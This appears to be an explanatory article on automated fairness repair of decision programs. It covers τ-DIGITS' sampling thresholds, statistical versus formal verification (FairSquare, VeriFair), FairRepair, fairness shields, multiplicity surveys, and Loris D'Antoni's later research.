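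The number of labels allowed to differ grows with the sample. With τ = 0.2, no label may differ in a sample of four people, but one may differ in a sample of five. A branch blocked early can therefore reopen later.

The risk is that the threshold excludes a good repair because of an unlucky sample. Suppose the desired repair is at distance k from the original. Each sampled person then has probability k of being someone about whom the two programs disagree, so the number of disagreements X among m people follows a binomial distribution. The added probability of failure is at most

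P(X > τm)

With m = 100, k = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, this is the probability of more than 20 disagreements when 10 are expected, which is below 0.001 by the exact binomial calculation. That calculation is worth doing, because a simpler bound in the paper, e^(−2m(τ−k)²), shows only that the probability is at most 0.14. The risk depends on the sample size but not on how flexible the repair model is. With ten people instead of 100 it is 7%, and ten was about the largest sample that the 2017 searches with many holes could handle.

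The adaptive version of τ-DIGITS sets τ without knowing k, the distance of a repair that nobody has found yet. It starts at τ = 1, which excludes nothing. Whenever it finds a fair program closer than the previous best, it lowers τ to that program's distance. A more cautious user could add a margin, but the experiments used none.

Without a margin, only the gap between the best repair found so far and a better one not yet found protects the search against unlucky samples. If the gap is large, the better repair will probably stay within the threshold. The search may well miss the better repair when the gap is small, but it would then gain little from finding it.

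### Tests of the faster search

Drews and colleagues first tested the search on artificial problems for which they could calculate the best possible distance. The programs were boxes in one, two or three dimensions, and each search ran for two minutes. In the one-dimensional problem they examined most closely, every version of the search came very close to the best distance, including the one without a threshold. The adaptive version did at least as well as those with fixed thresholds. Lower thresholds allowed more samples and so a stronger guarantee about the result, but this advantage shrank when the nearest fair program was further from the original, because the threshold then had to stay high.

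They then returned to the 18 fairness problems, giving DIGITS and adaptive τ-DIGITS the same samples and ten minutes for each problem. τ-DIGITS searched deeper on all of them, completing 2.4 times as many samples on average, and found closer repairs for 10. On the other eight, either DIGITS had already come close to the best repair or slow solver calls kept both searches shallow, since a threshold reduces the number of calls but doesn't make each one easier.

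The third test, which was unrelated to fairness, was to choose three settings for a thermostat: how strongly it heats, and the temperatures at which it switches on and off. The program simulates the room in a loop of up to 40 steps and reports whether the final temperature is within 2, 4 or 8 degrees of the target. The search tried to approach an ideal program that always reports success, rather than repair an unfair one. The condition required, among other things, that the temperature stay below 120 at each step with a probability above 0.9.

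The researchers wrote out every step of the loop for the solver. With five steps, the thermostat had too little time to reach the target, and ten steps gave better results. With 20 or 40 steps, the formulas became so complex that the search completed very few samples and the solutions got worse. The method could therefore design short versions of the controller but not the original 40-step one.

### Proofs in 2017, estimates in 2019

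The 2017 searches ended with a FairSquare proof, but the 2019 experiments relied on statistical checks throughout. Drews and colleagues estimated each probability from simulated inputs, to 95% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true probability. They acknowledge that these checks are potentially unsound, meaning they can accept a program that fails the condition.

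Such errors are more serious than one might expect from the 95% figure, because the search checks hundreds or thousands of candidates and so has many chances to make a mistake. It then returns the closest candidate that passed, and a program that falls just short of the fairness threshold is often closer to the original than any fair one. A single wrong acceptance can therefore make the search return an unfair program even if it also found fair ones. In the adaptive version, a wrong acceptance also lowers τ, which may cause the search to skip the labellings that lead to fair repairs.

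The ten improvements of 2019 are therefore good evidence of a faster search, but they do not prove that the new programs are fair. A user who needs a proof can still run FairSquare on the final program. In Drews's timings, FairSquare took less than five minutes on each of the six original programs under the plain network model, though repairs close to the threshold could take much longer.

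## Other repair methods, objections and D'Antoni's later work, 2019 to 2026

The 95% checks of 2019 were fast but risky in a search that tests thousands of candidates. VeriFair, a checker from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, also uses random samples but makes mistakes far less often. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) capped the probability of a wrong verdict at one in ten billion and ran it on the 39 problems from the FairSquare paper.

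VeriFair samples people from the population model, runs the decision program on each of them and estimates each group's selection rate, with a margin of error. It stops when the verdict would be the same for any rates within those margins. To decide when to stop, it uses an adaptive concentration inequality, a limit on sampling error that stays valid even when the stopping point depends on the data. An ordinary limit would not stay valid, because each check of the data is another chance to be misled.

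The tool settled all 39 problems, each in under 200 seconds, including the seven that FairSquare had left open in 2017. The slowest, a tree with 14 conditionals, took 190 seconds in Python and 0.58 seconds after the researchers rewrote it in C++. The new verdicts complete the results for the plain network model, under which four of the eleven learned programs are fair. Those four are the least accurate, at 65% to 74%, while the seven unfair programs are all at least 79% accurate.

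Because VeriFair only has to run a program, it can also check programs that FairSquare cannot translate into a formula. Bastani and colleagues tested it on a neural network that recognises drawings of dogs, using two other networks to generate the drawings as the population model. The networks have about 16 million parameters. To count as fair, the classifier had to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at least 0.85 times as often as dogs drawn by Americans. The actual ratio was about 0.59, and VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and ten minutes to find that the classifier failed the requirement.

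A search like DIGITS could use such a checker. If it tested 2,000 candidates, the probability of one or more wrong verdicts would be at most 2 in 10 million. Candidates close to the threshold would still be slow to check. When the researchers set the threshold for the drawing classifier to 0.59, almost exactly its true ratio, VeriFair had not produced an answer after 96 hours. Hoeffding's inequality implies that checking the hiring program with ranks 1 to 13.8 would take more than 400 million samples from each group. A faster checker also would not speed up the other half of DIGITS, in which an SMT solver has to find constants that fit a labelling. That step was already slow with six constants.

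### Repairing a tree from a dataset

When Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues built FairRepair, the only other fairness repair tool they knew of was DIGITS (*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests*, 2020). FairRepair takes a decision tree or a random forest (many trees that vote), along with a dataset of past cases, and needs no population model.

FairRepair changes the answers at the leaves of the tree, where each leaf stands for everyone who meets the same series of conditions. It first splits every leaf by sensitive group, so that men and women who reach the same leaf can get different answers. Each of the resulting pieces has one unknown, yes or no, and the dataset shows how many people it contains. For loans with a threshold of 0.8, the solver must satisfy

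women's approval rate ≥ 0.8 × men's approval rate

men's approval rate ≥ 0.8 × women's approval rate

number of changed decisions ≤ α × lower bound

The lower bound comes from a separate calculation of how far the approval rates have to move. The user picks α, which was between 1.05 and 2 in the experiments. If no set of answers works, FairRepair splits the leaves further, down to single records if necessary, and then gradually relaxes the limit on changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is fair on the dataset and changes at most α times as many decisions as the best possible repair.

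This guarantee is stronger than that of DIGITS, which holds only with high probability and only relative to robust programs. It is possible because FairRepair computes every probability by counting over a finite list of people, so it has no integrals to bound, but the guarantee covers only the people on that list.

Both tools have repaired trees learned from the census income data:

| | DIGITS (dt16) | FairRepair |
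|---|---|---|
| Fairness threshold | 0.85 | 0.9, in both directions |
| Attributes in the tree | at most 3 | at least 10 |
| Time | 10 minutes | under 5 minutes |
| Decisions changed | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| Can treat men and women differently | no | yes |

Zhang and colleagues caution that the results are not directly comparable. The last row probably explains part of the difference in decisions changed, since the hand-corrected version of dt16, which also treated women differently, was probably closer to the original than any version DIGITS found.

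The researchers defend the use of the sensitive attribute with an example. Suppose 80% of men have one kind of education and 80% of women have another. A program that uses only education must approve both kinds or neither, because approving just one would give the two groups very unequal approval rates. But a program that also uses sex can give different answers to a man and a woman whose records are otherwise identical, which individual fairness is meant to rule out. FairRepair always builds this option into its trees, and Zhang and colleagues list it as a matter for further study. In DIGITS, whoever writes the repair model makes the choice.

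FairRepair handles much larger models. It repaired trees with thousands of leaves on a dataset of 48,842 people. Forests of 30 trees took up to half an hour on average, and forests of 100 trees up to 90 minutes. With sex as the sensitive attribute and a strict threshold of 0.95, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 90.5%. The share of women with a favourable prediction rose from 11.3% to 29.3%, while the share of men barely changed. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because accuracy was measured as agreement with a dataset in which men have the favourable outcome almost three times as often as women.

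### Correcting decisions one at a time

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its decisions as it makes them. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes four types of program that do this. One type covers a fixed number of decisions and guarantees a fair outcome in every run. The other three work over repeated periods, with guarantees that depend on an assumption about how rarely members of each group appear. In tests on well-known datasets, the shielded classifiers were fair in every run of fixed length and in most of the periodic runs. They lost little utility in most cases, but lost more as the limit on bias tightened.

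DIGITS provides no such guarantee about actual outcomes. A program whose selection-rate ratio is 0.85 under the population model can still, by chance, select applicants from different groups at very unequal rates in a given month. A shield prevents that, but whether an applicant gets the job may then depend on who applied earlier.

### Choosing the population and the threshold

A repair that is fair for one population may be unfair for another. Suppose an employer repairs the hiring program so that it accepts ranks 1 to 15, which gives a ratio of 0.83. If the universities of minority applicants have an average rank of 16 instead of the assumed 15, the ratio falls to 0.78, below the required 0.8. The repair closest to the original program, which accepts ranks 1 to 13.8, barely meets the requirement and fails after a much smaller shift. Searching for the smallest change therefore tends to produce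 fragile repairs. A user could guard against this by requiring a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.8, but the repair would then change more decisions.

Zhang and colleagues object that the distribution of a population is hard to obtain in practice. Bastani and colleagues think it is easy, since one can fit a statistical model to data. Fitting a model may be easy, but the model is only as representative as its data, and the complaint that datasets may be unrepresentative is what led to population models. FairRepair has the same problem, because it assumes that the dataset represents the population perfectly.

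In the FairSquare paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues hoped that anyone who uses algorithms for sensitive decisions would someday have to prove that the process is fair. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a government agency could publish the population model. Employers then could not choose a convenient one, such as the independent model, under which any program that ignores sex passes. But the applicants for a particular job are not a cross-section of the census population, so the agency would have to publish many models, or rules for building them.

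Bastani and colleagues suggest doing without a model by running VeriFair on real people as they arrive. The tool would eventually detect an unfair program, but only after the program had made decisions about some of those people.

The threshold is also an input, so DIGITS does not depend on the figure of 0.8 from the US guidelines. If a regulator chose a different figure, the user would change one constant and run the search again. The effect on the repair could be large. In the hiring example, reaching 0.9 instead of 0.8 by changing the upper limit alone would require raising it from 13.8 to about 18.5, and the share of changed decisions would rise from 15% to 31%.

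### Explaining unfairness, and extending DIGITS

When ordinary verification fails, it usually produces a counterexample, a single input on which the program goes wrong. But a single applicant cannot show that two groups have different hiring rates. FairSquare's evidence of unfairness is instead a large collection of boxes, and Drews concedes in his dissertation that people cannot easily interpret it. DIGITS does not use this evidence, so it tries out labellings without information about why the program is unfair.

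An example in the FairSquare paper shows how useful an explanation can be. A program hires applicants from the top five colleges, along with anyone for whom

years of experience − college rank > −5

In the population model, minority applicants attend colleges that rank five places lower on average. FairSquare proved that the program fails a threshold of 0.9. The researchers read the code, concluded that college rank counted for too much and multiplied the years of experience by 5. FairSquare then proved the new version fair. The cause is easy to spot in a two-line formula, but it would not be easy to spot in a tree with 44 conditionals. Drews asks whether a tool could derive an explanation from the boxes and leaves the question for future work.

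Drews also plans to extend DIGITS. He writes that its current form handles only programs with two possible results, although the 2017 abstract by Albarghouthi and colleagues already mentions programs with a finite number of them. For a program that can approve, reject or refer an application, each node in the tree of labellings would need three branches. The convergence theorem would use the Natarajan dimension, which generalises the VC dimension to more than two outcomes. Drews does not know how this would affect the amount of searching. For numerical results, such as an interest rate, he suggests dividing the range into intervals and refining them step by step.

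Long loops, such as the 40-step thermostat, might become manageable if a formula could summarise a loop's overall effect. Drews also considers replacing the SMT solver with faster methods that sometimes miss a solution or return a wrong one. He leaves open whether a weaker form of the convergence guarantee would still hold.

### When several programs are equally good

DIGITS takes the original program as given, but that program might easily have been different, for example if the training data had been different. Drews's dissertation also presents Antidote, a tool that tries to prove that a decision tree would classify a person the same way even if someone had tampered with a few of its training records. There are far too many possible altered datasets to train a tree on each, so Antidote analyzes all the resulting trees together.

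Even with fixed data, several models are often about equally accurate but disagree about individual people, which researchers call multiplicity. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, earlier studies estimated that multiplicity affects 44% of test cases for linear models and 69% for decision trees. Some computer scientists and philosophers consider it a threat to fairness, because a model that is just as good might have accepted a rejected applicant. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked the public for its views on multiplicity and fairness. D'Antoni and Albarghouthi co-authored the study, which appeared at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2025.

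The researchers first had 199 people rate possible scenarios, then chose eight that differed in how much was at stake, how uncertain the right answer was and whether the decision was a reward or a punishment. The scenarios included tumour detection, tax audits and airline seat upgrades. The main survey had 358 usable responses from adults in the United States. Each participant read about one scenario and answered four questions about the fairness of the AI system. Participants answered the same questions again after learning that a second model matched human experts just as often as the first but sometimes reached a different decision from it.

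Overall, the fairness ratings did not change significantly. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points, and ratings of whether using the system was appropriate rose by 0.13. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but both changes were small, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

Participants had much clearer views about what to do when the models disagree. Each made eight choices between two randomly selected options. When offered the option, they chose a human expert 80% of the time and a random decision only 28%, although some philosophers consider a lottery the fairest solution. They also disliked the usual practice of picking one model and ignoring the other. The preference for a human was stronger when more was at stake.

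Meyer and colleagues note that participants may not have fully understood multiplicity, and that nobody told them whether the decision about their own case would vary between the models. They expect this information would have lowered the fairness ratings. They also doubt that human review is practical when the models disagree about a large share of cases. They suggest first combining several models to reduce the disagreements, then leaving only the remaining cases to people.

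Repairs can suffer from multiplicity too. The hiring example has two nearly equal repairs, ranks 1 to 13.8 and ranks 6 to 10. DIGITS returns the one with the smaller measured distance, which amounts to the practice the participants disliked. Since DIGITS already stores its candidate repairs, it could also list the applicants whom the best few treat differently and let a person decide those cases.

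### D'Antoni's current research

Fairness is now a small part of how D'Antoni's work is presented. His UC San Diego faculty profile lists language models that follow specifications among his main interests, and mentions decision-making software as one area where his research has been used, along with network configurations and personalised education. UC San Diego's *“Great Department, Great People!” Accomplished Computer Scientist Loris D’Antoni’s Path to CSE* (2025) says that D'Antoni wants to help people who may have no technical background. To do this, he combines formal techniques with machine learning to generate code with the properties a user asks for. D'Antoni told the university that his work also helps people indirectly, because code with fewer bugs means fewer internet outages.
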